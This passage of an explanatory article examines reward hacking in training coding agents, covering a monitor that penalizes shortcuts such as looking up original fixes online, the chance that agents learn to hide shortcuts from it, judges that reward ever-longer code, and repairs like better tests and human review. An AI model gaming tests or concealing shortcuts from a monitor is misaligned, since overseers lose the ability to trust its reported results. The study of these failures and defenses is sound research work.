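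The other judge is a monitor that reads the full record of an agent's work during training and penalizes shortcuts, such as opening the original fix online. A reviewing agent regularly searches new attempts for shortcuts that the monitor doesn't yet detect. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed without a flagged shortcut rose from 40% to 61%, while the share that passed with one fell from 29% to under 1%. The total pass rate therefore fell from 69% to 61%, so a team that looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse.

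The same monitor penalized shortcuts and measured them, so an agent that had learned to hide its shortcuts would also appear to take none. The change is large enough that hiding probably doesn't explain all of it, but human review of a sample of unflagged passes would be a better test.

The Qwen Team found that judges scoring web pages from source code and screenshots encouraged longer and longer code. A judge that had software click through the page and then scored the recorded behavior avoided this and gave better results. Training depends on a judge's individual comparisons, which can be less reliable than its overall rankings. One judge ranked eight models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.905, but agreed with people on only 34% to 36% of individual comparisons.

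### Which repairs have evidence behind them

The evidence most directly supports improving the tests, and developers don't need to rewrite every suite. In Zhang's experiment, 18 of the 250 tasks produced about half of the false positives, and one round of sampling before training is enough to find tasks whose tests pass wrong programs. MBPP+ shows that the new tests need checking too. At this scale, better tests have mainly been shown to make the training score more accurate, though Gureja and colleagues did get better models from them.

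If an exact check exists but is impractical to run at every step, running it occasionally can be enough. Egashira and colleagues switched to the true checker once every 10 steps, which mostly fixed the runs that had stopped improving, but the run that collapsed needed it every second step.

A second judge helps most when it is much stronger than the model it judges. In an exploratory test, Zhang had GPT-5.6 read programs by the small trained models without running them. It separated false positives that were really wrong from correct programs with an AUC of about 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.89 to 0.90. But on false positives from its own code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.62, and another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, scored 0.64 on those from its own code. Each did about as badly on the other's code, so the problem seems to be that strong models' errors are hard to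 detect, not that the models were judging their own work. Similarly, Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers were right 53% of the time about mistakes that capable agents had missed. A judge can still be useful for narrower jobs, such as checking whether tests match their instructions or whether an agent looked up the answer.

There is good evidence that human review of disagreements can correct verdicts. When the two MBPP suites disagreed, reviewers found that the stricter one had correctly identified wrong code only about half the time, so trusting it would have created many false negatives. None of these experiments trained a model on the reviewed verdicts, so the benefit for training is still unmeasured. Review may take less work than it sounds, because these errors need correcting only once. After a person corrects the expected outputs for the capital-letters task, every later attempt at it gets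 the right verdict.
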